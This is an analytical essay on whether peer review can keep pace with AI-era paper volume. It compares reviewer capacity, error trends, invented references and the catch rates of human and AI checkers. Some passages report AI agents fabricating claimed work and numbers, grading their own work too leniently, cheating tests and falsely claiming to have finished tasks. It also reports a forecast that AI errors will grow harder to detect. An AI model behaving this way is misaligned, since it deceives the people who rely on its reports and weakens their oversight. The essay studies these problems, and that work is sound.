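### The supply of reviewers

arXiv relies on volunteer moderators. Xataka puts their number at between 150 and 300. arXiv's own figures are more precise but older: *2020 update* gives 180, and *Annual Report 2023* gives 205, including 17 who joined that year. Submissions grew by 34 percent between 2019 and 2023, while the number of moderators grew by only 14 percent. Even then, arXiv reported that many categories needed more moderators and that the high number of papers for each one was making delays longer and more frequent.

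arXiv received 85 submissions per moderator in an average month of 2023. If it had 300 moderators in September 2026, the top of Xataka's range, it received 135 per moderator that month. It would have needed about 475 moderators to match the 2023 ratio.

Each submission also seems to create more work than before. arXiv's support team handled just over 3,000 tickets in October 2023, when the server received 20,710 papers. In September 2026, staff and moderators faced almost 9,000 tickets for 40,363 papers. Tickets roughly tripled while submissions nearly doubled, so the number of tickets per 100 papers rose from about 15 to about 22. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

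However, moderators confirm only that a submission is on topic and of interest to scientists, follows the accepted standards of scholarly communication and belongs in its category. They do not referee it, so the overload at arXiv does not by itself lower the share of papers that get a real check for errors. It does affect how well arXiv keeps out papers not worth checking.

Journal editors have to ask more people to review a paper before somebody agrees. Reviewers at a major submission system accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024, according to data that Achim cites alongside his model of peer review from the publishing technology company Silverchair. An editor who wanted two reviewers therefore had to invite about five people in 2018 and about nine in 2024.

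People agreed to do about as much reviewing in 2024 as in 2018, or more. They accepted a smaller share of invitations, but the number of invitations more than doubled. For every 100 invitations in 2018, which produced 43 acceptances, editors sent at least 200 in 2024, which produced at least 44. The acceptance rate can fall even if nobody reviews less, because someone willing to review four papers a year accepts 40 percent of ten requests but only 20 percent of twenty. As Achim notes, capacity also depends on how many people are in the reviewer pool.

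Researchers were becoming less likely to accept review invitations long before generative AI. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015. The shortage becomes much worse when submissions rise by 20 or 30 percent a year while the supply of reviews stays roughly level.

Capacity can grow quickly when an organisation prioritises recruiting. AAAI tripled its programme committee, which oversees and carries out peer review, to 28,000 members for the 2026 conference. Submissions only doubled, so the number of committee members per paper rose by about half. The publisher MDPI also expanded its staff faster than its submissions, which rose by 12 percent in 2025. Research Information's *MDPI reports 12 per cent rise in submissions in 2025 annual results* says it took on 1,700 new staff, and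 MDPI's own *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026) puts its total staff at more than 8,000. If none of the new staff replaced people who left, the workforce grew by about 27 percent. But these staff work in areas such as research integrity, editorial operations and technology, and MDPI still needs outside experts to judge the science.

Even AAAI's expansion might not be enough to keep the number of undetected errors from rising. In the worked example's original field, where each paper gets five hours of review and averages 0.5 errors, doubling the number of papers requires about 3.4 times as many review hours to keep undetected errors at 184. Tripling the hours leaves 223 errors undetected, compared with 607 if no hours are added. These figures assume that errors per paper stay the same and that new reviewers are as good as the old ones and give as much time.

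### Experience and time per paper

If AAAI's committee tripled in a year, at least two thirds of its members were not on the previous year's committee. Some of these newcomers will already have experience from reviewing for other conferences, though Verma notes that early-career researchers, such as graduate students and postdoctoral scholars, do much of the peer review in academia, and rapid recruitment probably draws on them even more heavily. According to The Decoder, NeurIPS's need for ever more reviewers led to problems with oversight, thoroughness and matching papers to reviewers with the right expertise, but it gives no measurements of these problems.

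A headcount also doesn't measure how many hours reviewers work. After AAAI removed submissions that broke its rules, 22,977 papers remained, and each received at least two human reviews and one AI review. That is at least about 46,000 human reviews, or about 1.6 per committee member. This average load is modest, although some members supervise other reviewers and do not write reviews. Total hours per submitted paper would have fallen only if the average member spent less than two thirds as much time on the work as the average member did the year before. Recruiting reluctant reviewers could lower the average time, but it is unclear by how much.

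Some indirect evidence comes from a sample of 18,787 ICLR submissions, in which Knight estimated that the link between acceptance and later citations had weakened. Knight suggests that reviewers had less attention to give each paper, and that AI had made good writing so easy to produce that it no longer helped them identify strong work. The result is consistent with reviewers spending less time or care on each paper, but citations measure influence, and a paper with a serious error can still be cited often.

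Each paper submitted to arXiv appears to need more of moderators' time than before. Data & Society reports that moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, but now face meaningless papers that are polished and full of citations, and often only a more careful reading exposes them. CERN Courier reports that the number of submissions held for closer review has grown even faster than the rejection rate, and that arXiv's Sigurðsson calls this "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. Ordinary readers also have less time for each paper. According to RMF24, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard acknowledges that it has become impossible to go through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the most valuable ones.

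Authors can add to review capacity by checking AI output themselves. In a survey that Achim cites, 46 percent of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking what it produced. How many errors this checking removes depends on how well authors can spot mistakes in work they did not do themselves.

The table compares growth in output with growth in the number of people who screen, manage or review it. Only the AAAI row directly concerns peer review, because arXiv's moderators and MDPI's staff are not referees.

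| Organisation | Period | Growth in submissions | Growth in people | Change in submissions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2019 to 2023 | 34% | 14% (moderators, from 180 to 205) | up 17% |
| arXiv | October 2023 to September 2026 | 95% | between −27% and +46% (moderators, from 205 to between 150 and 300) | up 33% to 166% |
| AAAI | 2025 to 2026 conference | about 100% | about 200% (programme committee) | down about 33% |
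| MDPI | 2024 to 2025 | 12% | about 27% (staff) | down about 12% |

*The MDPI row assumes that all 1,700 new staff were a net addition.*

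## Whether errors per paper are falling

Submissions to arXiv rose 51 percent in the year to September 2026. If the share of errors that go undetected stayed constant, errors per paper would have had to fall by about a third to keep the number of undetected errors level. Two studies that used an AI checker to compare papers from different periods found opposite trends. The number of mistakes per paper at leading AI venues rose up to 2025, while the share of mathematics papers with a major error fell sharply in the late summer of 2026.

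### More mistakes in AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues spread their sample of 2,500 published AI papers evenly over the years. They took 100 papers a year from NeurIPS, 200 a year from ICLR, and 400 in all from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. GPT-5 listed possible mistakes in each paper, then in a second pass removed apparent false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive. The average NeurIPS paper had 3.8 mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The ICLR average rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and the journal's from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025.

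The rise at NeurIPS is unlikely to be due to chance. Judging by the standard error for the whole sample, the error count typically varies by about two from paper to paper, so an average over 100 papers should be accurate to within about 0.4. File length is a more serious concern, because NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file only in 2024–2025, and a longer file has more room for mistakes. But the average still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

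The study's own authors examined all 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers, each with at least one flagged as potentially substantive. They confirmed 263, or 83 percent. Some of the false alarms came from errors in converting the PDFs to text, such as a square root sign dropped from a formula. The authors pooled papers from different years, so the 83 percent could hide a change over time. For false alarms to account for the entire rise at NeurIPS, the share of flagged mistakes that were real would have had to fall by more than a third between 2021 and 2025. That seems unlikely, though a smaller drop could account for part of the rise. The checker also found only 60 percent of the mistakes in a planted-error test, so the true averages are probably higher than the reported ones.

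Most of these mistakes were too small to change a conclusion. One robotics paper, for example, gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But an invalid step in a 2020 paper on optimal control undid three of its four main theoretical results. The checker marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive in 24 percent of ICLR papers, 31 percent of NeurIPS papers and 36 percent of the journal's papers. At NeurIPS, this share also rose over the years. The share of papers with such a mistake is a better guide to serious errors than the averages are, although it doesn't show how many each paper contains.

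Mistakes per paper at NeurIPS rose by about 12 percent a year between 2021 and 2025. If accepted papers increased as fast as submissions, at about 18 percent a year, the total number of mistakes in the proceedings rose by about 32 percent a year. AI writing tools are probably not the whole cause, because Bianchi and colleagues describe the growth as steady, and their ICLR sample starts more than four years before ChatGPT. They suspect tight deadlines, faster publishing and overloaded reviewers.

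Their checker read papers without the accompanying code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen experimental papers with their released code. A second pass then tried to refute each finding. In the 87 papers with retrievable code, the system reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 findings and judged 1.7 percent of them incorrect and 10 percent either incorrect or trivial.

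Most of the discrepancies were missing code or code that did not do what the paper described. Missing code is not an error in itself, so 609 is far too high as a count of errors. But when the code and text differ, the paper may well report a false result, and a checker that reads only the text would not notice. The audit covers a single year, so it cannot show a trend.

### Fewer false theorems in mathematics

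The evidence that errors per paper are falling comes from MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich and one of the study's five authors, describes the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. A counterexample satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions but not its conclusion, so a single one refutes the theorem.

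Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity. Gehrunger does not say whether people or models did the verifying, whereas Bianchi and colleagues reported how many complaints their human reviewers confirmed. However, a counterexample is easier to confirm than most criticisms of a paper, because anyone who knows the field can work through it.

The earlier group had 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and the later group had 137 papers from August and September 2026. The study used three grades of severity. An "edge" case is a gap in the literal wording where the intended meaning is clear, a minor error has a simple repair, and a major error requires reworking a central claim. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula for undetected errors to these figures.

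| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August to September 2026 | Growth in papers that would cancel the fall | Change in number of such papers if volume grows 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | 39 of 656 (5.95%) | 2 of 137 (1.46%) | 4.1-fold | down 63% |
| Minor error | 200 of 656 (30.5%) | 22 of 137 (16.1%) | 1.9-fold | down 20% |
| Edge case | 183 of 656 (27.9%) | 30 of 137 (21.9%) | 1.3-fold | up 19% |
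| Any of the three | 422 of 656 (64.3%) | 54 of 137 (39.4%) | 1.6-fold | down 7% |

*The numbers of papers follow from the percentages in the study. The last column uses the growth of all arXiv submissions between September 2025 and September 2026.*

Submissions would have to grow about fourfold to cancel the fall in major errors, which would take arXiv more than three years at 51 percent a year. On these figures, the number of papers with a major error that the model could detect fell by well over half, despite the growth in submissions. Mathematics may be growing more slowly than arXiv as a whole, in which case the number fell further.

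But the later rate rests on just two papers out of 137, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5 percent. Some real decline is likely, because if the rate had not changed, the chance of so few major errors in the later group would be only about 1 in 60. The size of the decline is much less certain. If the true later rate were 5 percent, growth of about 20 percent in the number of papers would cancel the fall, and arXiv grew by far more than that. If six of the later papers had contained major errors instead of two, the estimated total number of such papers would have risen 11 percent instead of falling 63 percent.

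The figures for milder problems are more reliable because they are based on more papers, but they show a smaller improvement. The share of papers with any counterexample fell from 64 to 39 percent, and a 51 percent growth in volume would offset nearly all of that decline.

### Cleaner papers or better-hidden errors

Gehrunger gives two possible reasons for the fall. The one he considers likely is that some authors now run an AI check before they post a paper, and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. It is also cheap. Bianchi and colleagues' checker cost less than 50 cents per paper, and of the 207 corrections it proposed for confirmed mistakes, 157 were right. (An author who accepted all of them without looking would have put 50 bad corrections into print.)

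The other reason is that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. In August and September 2026, more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI. Gehrunger thinks this might explain part of the fall.

The two explanations have very different consequences for undetected errors. Suppose, for illustration, that no paper has more than one major error and that GPT-6.1 Sol originally found 60 percent of major errors, the same share that Bianchi and colleagues' older checker found of a different kind of planted mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol found a major error in 5.95 percent of papers, so the true rate would be 9.9 percent, and another 4 percent of papers would contain major errors it missed.

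If authors have started to run similar checks, they have removed errors that the model can find and left the others. The true rate is then about 5.4 percent, which is the 4 percent that the model missed before plus the 1.46 percent that it still finds. With 51 percent more papers, the number with a major error has fallen by 17 percent, far less than the 63 percent in the table. If authors make as many errors as before and the model has become worse at finding them, the true rate is still 9.9 percent. The model's catch rate has then dropped from 60 to 15 percent, and the number of papers with a major error has risen by 51 percent.

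Even if the first explanation is right, the total number of errors may not have fallen. If the model originally found less than about 45 percent of major errors, the growth in papers would have added more errors than authors removed. The study cannot settle this, because it used the same sort of checker that the authors probably used, and the two checkers are likely to tend to miss the same errors.

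Searching for counterexamples also misses some errors. If a theorem is true but its proof is invalid, no counterexample exists. The model can also miss a false theorem if the counterexamples are too large or strange for it to construct. Both periods' figures would leave out these errors.

Researchers could test the two explanations separately. They could compare papers whose authors report an AI check with similar papers whose authors do not, and plant the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs to see whether the model finds fewer in the AI-written ones. Until someone does this, the MathArena figures are good evidence that papers contain fewer errors of the kind that current models find easily, but weak evidence about other errors.

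Errors may really have risen in AI papers and fallen in mathematics papers. Bianchi and colleagues' averages include minor mistakes and stop at 2025. The MathArena team counted only false theorems. The fall it found came in August and September 2026, after what Gehrunger describes as a drastic recent improvement in AI's ability to catch mistakes. Errors per paper could have risen for years and then started to fall once authors had a good checker. Running one checker on AI papers from both 2025 and 2026 would help to show whether errors have started to fall there too.

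### Invented references

References are much easier to check than theorems, since the cited work either exists or does not. Language models sometimes make up references, and several groups have counted how many of these reach published papers.

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers. They list 100 confirmed hallucinations in 51 papers, about 1 percent of those scanned (the heading of their table gives 53). Some are unmistakable, such as a reference whose authors are "Firstname Lastname and Others". Others might be human errors, such as a reference to a real paper with two authors missing and a wrong one added. At least three reviewers had read each paper. As The Decoder points out, GPTZero sells the scanning software, so it has an interest in a high count.

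Nevertheless, Shmatko and colleagues' figure of 1 percent seems low. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely invented references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers. It used a strict definition that covered only works that do not exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, and excluded a wrong year or venue. Part of the gap arises because Shmatko and colleagues say they discovered hundreds of cases but list only 100 that they had confirmed and that nobody had reported before, which makes their 1 percent a minimum.

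The one-in-twenty figure could be too high, because it includes likely cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, checked suspicious references manually and attributed most of them to mismatched database records, valid variants or ordinary slips. It still confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main 2026 conference, SIGCSE TS, 2.3 percent of papers had at least one invented reference.

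The trend in errors per paper is clearer than the number of errors per paper. *ICML disqualifies 497 papers over AI misuse* (Choi, 2026) reports a Columbia University study of PubMed, a database of medical research. The study found that one in 2,828 papers cited at least one nonexistent work in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold, and any growth in the number of papers would increase the total further. Russinovich and colleagues also found increases at several computer science conferences after the release of ChatGPT.

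An invented reference usually leaves a paper's conclusion intact, so most of these cases are not undetected errors. They are evidence about how carefully papers are checked, because the author cannot have read a reference that does not exist, and the reviewers either did not look it up or did not object. These counts do not show whether the same papers also contain invented results. Invented references could become more common while false theorems become rarer, if some authors use AI to check their work and others use it only to write.

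### Papers written by AI agents

Errors are still common when agents do the whole project. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories for unpublished ideas for following up their own papers, and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. These ideas became 15 tasks in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine AI agents each attempted every task, running experiments and writing up the results, for a total of 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 (84 percent) failed a check of research integrity, most commonly because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

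*Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reported values match the recorded outputs and whether the code does what the text describes. The benchmark then combined the four verdicts. To pass the integrity check, a paper had to satisfy every criterion that counted. Under this rule, a paper with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would pass only 36 percent of the time. The 84 percent is therefore the share of papers with at least one integrity defect, and some of those defects may not affect the conclusion.

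According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its higher pass rate suggests that agents' error rates are falling quickly. But each agent had only 15 papers, and Astra's four failures are compatible with a true failure rate of 8 to 55 percent. Astra was also the judge, and a model may be lenient towards work that resembles its own.

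Nobody has put human-written papers through the same check, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents make several times as many errors as people. Many human-written papers might fail it. Only 8 percent of the NeurIPS papers in Iversen and colleagues' sample had code that the AI auditor could find for every result it traced.

Agents seem to be poor judges of their own work. EconoTimes reports that reviewers found the agent too forgiving in 58 of 64 self-assessments. A separate check by another agent may help. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, a fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents verified results by proof or computation where they could. The partial human check found no major error. Those agents worked mostly on theory, where a proof assistant can confirm some results, whereas Kim and colleagues' agents had to run experiments and report them accurately.

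The average error rate also depends on the share of papers that agents write, so it can rise even if people and agents both become more accurate. In an invented example, 10 percent of human-written papers and 80 percent of agent-written papers contain a serious error, and agents write 1 percent of all papers, which makes the overall rate 10.7 percent. If the two rates then fell to 8 and 30 percent while the agents' share grew to 20 percent, the overall rate would rise to 12.4 percent.

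## What human reviewers and AI checkers miss

A change in the error rate would matter less if reviewers caught most serious errors. In controlled trials, a human reviewer catches only about a quarter to a third of them. AI checkers have caught far more in planted-error tests, but different checkers tend to miss the same errors, and people still have to check which of the flagged errors are real.

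### Human reviewers in controlled trials

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and gave all three to every reviewer. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. In an earlier trial at the same journal, 221 reviewers read a paper with eight planted weaknesses. They found two on average, nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none.

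Reviewers noticed one error more often than any other: biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the first report on the trial, compared reviewers who attended a workshop or studied a self-taught package with an untrained control group. After training, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and the control group found 2.13. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviewed ten trials and found only low-certainty evidence that training improves error detection, with trained reviewers finding 3.25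 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist barely changed how completely papers reported their methods.

Reviewers can still correctly reject a very bad paper. Even in the control group, 76 percent recommended rejection, since two or three major errors are reason enough. But if a paper has only one major error and reviewers find each error about 30 percent of the time, about 70 percent of them would miss it.

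They also worked quickly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 117 minutes per paper with training and 109 without. By coincidence, the invented curve in the worked example predicts that a reviewer who spends 109 minutes on a paper will catch 30 percent of its errors. The example's original assumptions of five hours per paper and a 63 percent catch rate were therefore probably optimistic. If reviewers already miss 70 percent of errors, hurrying them can't make the miss rate much worse, and there is more room for a better checker to improve it.

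Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. Three reviewers who each caught 30 percent of errors independently would together catch 66 percent. Some evidence suggests that reviewers notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer made only 26 percent of the criticisms that the first had made. If two reviewers notice problems independently, this share equals the second reviewer's catch rate, and 26 percent is close to the rates in the BMJ trials. The comparison is loose, because many criticisms are matters of judgement and not errors.

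### Workload and reliance on automation

The BMJ trials did not vary how many papers a reviewer had to read, so they can't show whether overloaded reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. The more direct evidence comes from outside peer review. In the study of people supervising an automated system, participants resolved fewer of the conflicts the system had missed when their workload rose.

The evidence on peer review is mostly about reviewers' time. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, reports that committee members at the main computer architecture conferences each review about 15 papers and spend about a day on each, and that submissions there rose by an average of 30 to 50 percent in a year. If a committee stayed the same size and its members spent the same total time reviewing, a 40 percent rise would cut the time per paper from an eight-hour day to a little under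 six hours. On the worked example's curve, the miss rate would rise from 20 to 32 percent. With 40 percent more papers as well, the number of undetected errors would more than double.

That calculation uses an invented curve, and real reviewers might work longer or skip parts that rarely contain errors. Reviewers do seem to skip some checks when time is short. One scientist in Kim and colleagues' study was impressed that an AI reviewer had compared a physics paper with its source code, and said they did not do this regularly because it would take too long. The AI reviewer had found an inconsistency that made it unclear which version of the method the authors had run, which none of the paper's human reviewers had raised.

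Reviewers who receive an AI report first may also read less carefully. Suppose that an AI checker catches 70 percent of errors, and that a person catches 30 percent of any errors, including those the checker missed. Together they miss 21 percent. If the person relies on the checker and catches only 15 percent, they miss about 26 percent, still far fewer than the 70 percent a careful person would miss alone. The effect is larger for errors that the checker cannot detect at all, because the person is the only check on them and the miss rate rises from 70 to 85 percent.

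### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI-generated research than in human research. They base this partly on behaviour that researchers have already observed and partly on a forecast.

Bowkis and colleagues predict that misleading AI work will become harder to detect, partly because training for human approval mainly removes the mistakes that judges notice. They cite compelling but false proofs and unfinished work that models oversold as examples of how models already produce work that looks better than it is. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. However, Bowkis and colleagues also write that many such errors are currently relatively easy to catch.

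Agents may also make mistakes that people would not. In the institute's hypothetical example, a file name gives away the purpose of a test. Models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test might also reveal its purpose in ways that a human reviewer would not think to check.

Unusual mistakes are better documented in AI reviews than in AI research. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study made 260 comments about weaknesses in AI reviews, which the team sorted into 16 types that human reviewers did not share. The most common was treating a field's normal practice as a flaw. One AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep internal. The specialists recognised these mistakes easily, so unfamiliar mistakes are not always hard to spot, although someone from another field might have believed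 the criticism of the physics paper.

The institute's third claim, that alignment solutions for highly capable AI may rest on arguments people cannot follow, is entirely a prediction. Such arguments might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. More review hours would not help, because reviewers would catch almost no errors however long they spent on the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira may have met an early version of this problem. They write that they lack the time, and for some results perhaps the ability, to decide which of their agents' results to trust.

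Researchers could test some of these predictions. Bowkis and colleagues propose a planted-error test for alignment research, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. Comparing the results with catch rates for similar human errors would show whether AI errors are harder to find, although deliberately hidden errors are probably harder to find than honest ones.

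### How much AI checkers catch

The main reply to the argument about volume is that AI can also check papers, so checking can grow with computing power. The best system in Litvak's planted-error test cost about 30 cents per paper. At that price, checking every paper that arXiv received in September 2026 would cost about $12,000.

Litvak drew the 100 errors in his ten psychology papers from a list of 62 types, including faulty statistics, unsupported causal claims and missing information. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, and the weakest of the eleven systems, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Running the same model again found no more errors, but different models found different ones, and all eleven systems together caught 93.

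The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak created by deleting text. From one paper he removed the statements about pre-registration (recording an analysis plan before seeing the data) and about having reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without those statements, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about them.

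Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, using papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. Their best system was the open-source tool OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5. OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, so it can detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. It caught 71.6 percent of the planted errors, compared with 59.8 percent when GPT-5.5 read each paper in a single pass. The six models they tried in OpenAIReview caught 83.3 percent between them.

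The best system caught 85 percent of flaws in experimental design and analysis, 83 percent of false claims and 70 percent of errors in reasoning. It caught only 47 percent of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index.

| Test | Planted errors | Checker | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Nine major errors in each of three medical papers | One human reviewer | 29% to 33% |
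| Litvak | 100 errors in ten psychology papers | Weakest AI system | 30% |
| Litvak | The same 100 errors | Best AI system | 71% |
| Litvak | The same 100 errors | All systems together | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors of four kinds in 24 papers from eight fields | Best AI system | 72% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same errors | Six models together | 83% |

The best AI systems caught more than twice the share of errors that human reviewers did, but the papers and errors were different, so the rows don't allow a direct comparison between the two.

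In the worked example, with 10,000 papers and 1,000 errors, a checker would leave 290 errors if it caught 71 percent, 170 if it caught 83 percent, and 70 if it caught 93 percent. The field missed 184 before AI. At the two higher rates, automated checking could therefore more than make up for a tenfold increase in papers, if the rates held for real errors and authors fixed everything the checkers found. But if 7 percent of errors always escape, the number of undetected errors would pass 184 again at about 26,000 papers.

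### False alarms

Someone has to decide which of an AI checker's comments are right. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, and at most a small share of them concerned the 71 planted errors it caught. Many of the others may have been about real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. At the same rate, 10,000 papers would produce about 512,000 comments. Reading each for one minute would take about 8,500 hours, more than the 5,000 hours of review available in the worked example. Judging them properly would take much longer. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours rating criticisms, or about seven minutes on each.

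Authors could do much of this work, since they know their papers best, but they also have an interest in dismissing correct comments. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to classify the likely reasons why users of the public version of OpenAIReview had voted down 283 comments. The model classified 109 as false alarms and 63 as correct comments that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5 percent of all comments, so these numbers do not give an overall rate of false alarms.

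Kim and colleagues provide a better estimate, because specialists judged every criticism. They found that 86 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, as were 84 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82 percent of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. For the human reviewers whom the specialists rated best and worst on each paper, the figures were 92 and 79 percent. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but no more often than the worst. Their correct criticisms were also more likely to concern something important. Sixty percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent of those from the best human reviewers. However, each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper, and a system that lists 50 may be less selective.

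An AI reviewer can make more comments without a larger share of them being bad. Kim and colleagues also built an automated benchmark from these reviews and used it to test their own reviewing tool, which runs on GPT-5.4. When they raised its limit from five to 15 comments per paper, the share of good human criticisms that it also made rose from 27 to 42 percent, and about 95 percent of its comments still met all three standards. OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.7, made 41 percent of the human criticisms, but only 58 percent of its comments met the standards. The comparison favours the team's own tool and relies on AI graders, though those graders agreed with the specialists on correctness about as often as the specialists agreed with one another.

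False alarms become a bigger problem as papers get better. Suppose a checker catches 71 percent of serious errors and falsely reports one serious error in every paper. When papers average 0.5 serious errors, 26 percent of its alarms are correct. When they average 0.1, only 7 percent are, and people may reasonably stop reading the alarms. A field could still use them to choose which papers people should examine, rather than to correct every error.

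### Planted errors and natural errors

The catch rate in a planted-error test depends on which errors the tester plants. The systems easily caught Litvak's first set, so he made the errors harder, partly by deleting text as well as altering it. Easier errors would have given a much higher figure than 71 percent, and more omissions would have given a lower one. He also sampled evenly from his types of error, although some are probably far more common than others in real papers.

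Some of the errors may not be real. Litvak only spot-checked his. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid, two not true errors and five ambiguous. If this sample is typical and their best system ignored all the doubtful ones, it caught about 87 percent of the valid errors instead of 71.6 percent. On the other hand, a language model generated the errors, and it may tend to produce mistakes that other models detect easily.

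Nobody has a complete list of the natural errors in a set of papers, so tests on natural errors need a substitute. One is to count how many of the human reviewers' criticisms an AI reviewer also makes. Wu does this for 20 computer architecture papers and counts AI comments without a human counterpart as false alarms, which is too harsh if human reviewers miss most problems. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26 percent of AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and specialists judged 82 percent of those correct.

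In the same study, the three models together made only 59 percent of the human criticisms that specialists had judged correct, significant and well supported, whereas groups of models caught 83 and 93 percent of the errors in the planted-error tests. The limit of five criticisms explains some of the difference, and the models were older than those used in the planted-error tests, but natural problems may also be harder to find. Recognizing many of them requires knowledge of the field. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of human and AI comments on machine-learning papers, people wrote 39 percent of all comments but 80 percent of those about a paper as a whole, such as its novelty.

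AI checkers find serious errors that were not planted as tests. Wu describes trials of a Google tool at two computer science conferences, in which 35 percent of authors with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The figure doesn't account for gaps that went unnoticed.

Omissions are difficult for people to notice too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. BMJ reviewers found a larger share of planted errors. A reader can see a wrong number on the page, but can notice an omission only by knowing what the paper should contain. AI reviewers also claim that something is missing when the paper contains it, which was the subject of 37 of the complaints in Kim and colleagues' study. One AI reviewer criticised an air-quality paper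 for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to the correction. Asking AI checkers to look harder for omissions may therefore produce more of these false alarms.

### Shared blind spots

Some errors are hard for every model, and adding similar models does little to catch them. If the eleven systems in Litvak's test had missed errors independently, their catch rates imply that about one error in 6,500 would have been missed by all of them, but seven in 100 were. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, independent misses would have left 0.7 percent of the errors undetected by any of the six models, but 16.7 percent went undetected.

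The effect is easiest to measure when models vote on questions with known answers. Suppose that k judges vote and that their errors have an average correlation of r. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 items and measured an average correlation of 0.391. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

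As the number of judges (k) grows, the formula approaches 1/r. With a correlation (r) of 0.391, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent ones. Using more computing power to run more judges does not by itself make them more independent.

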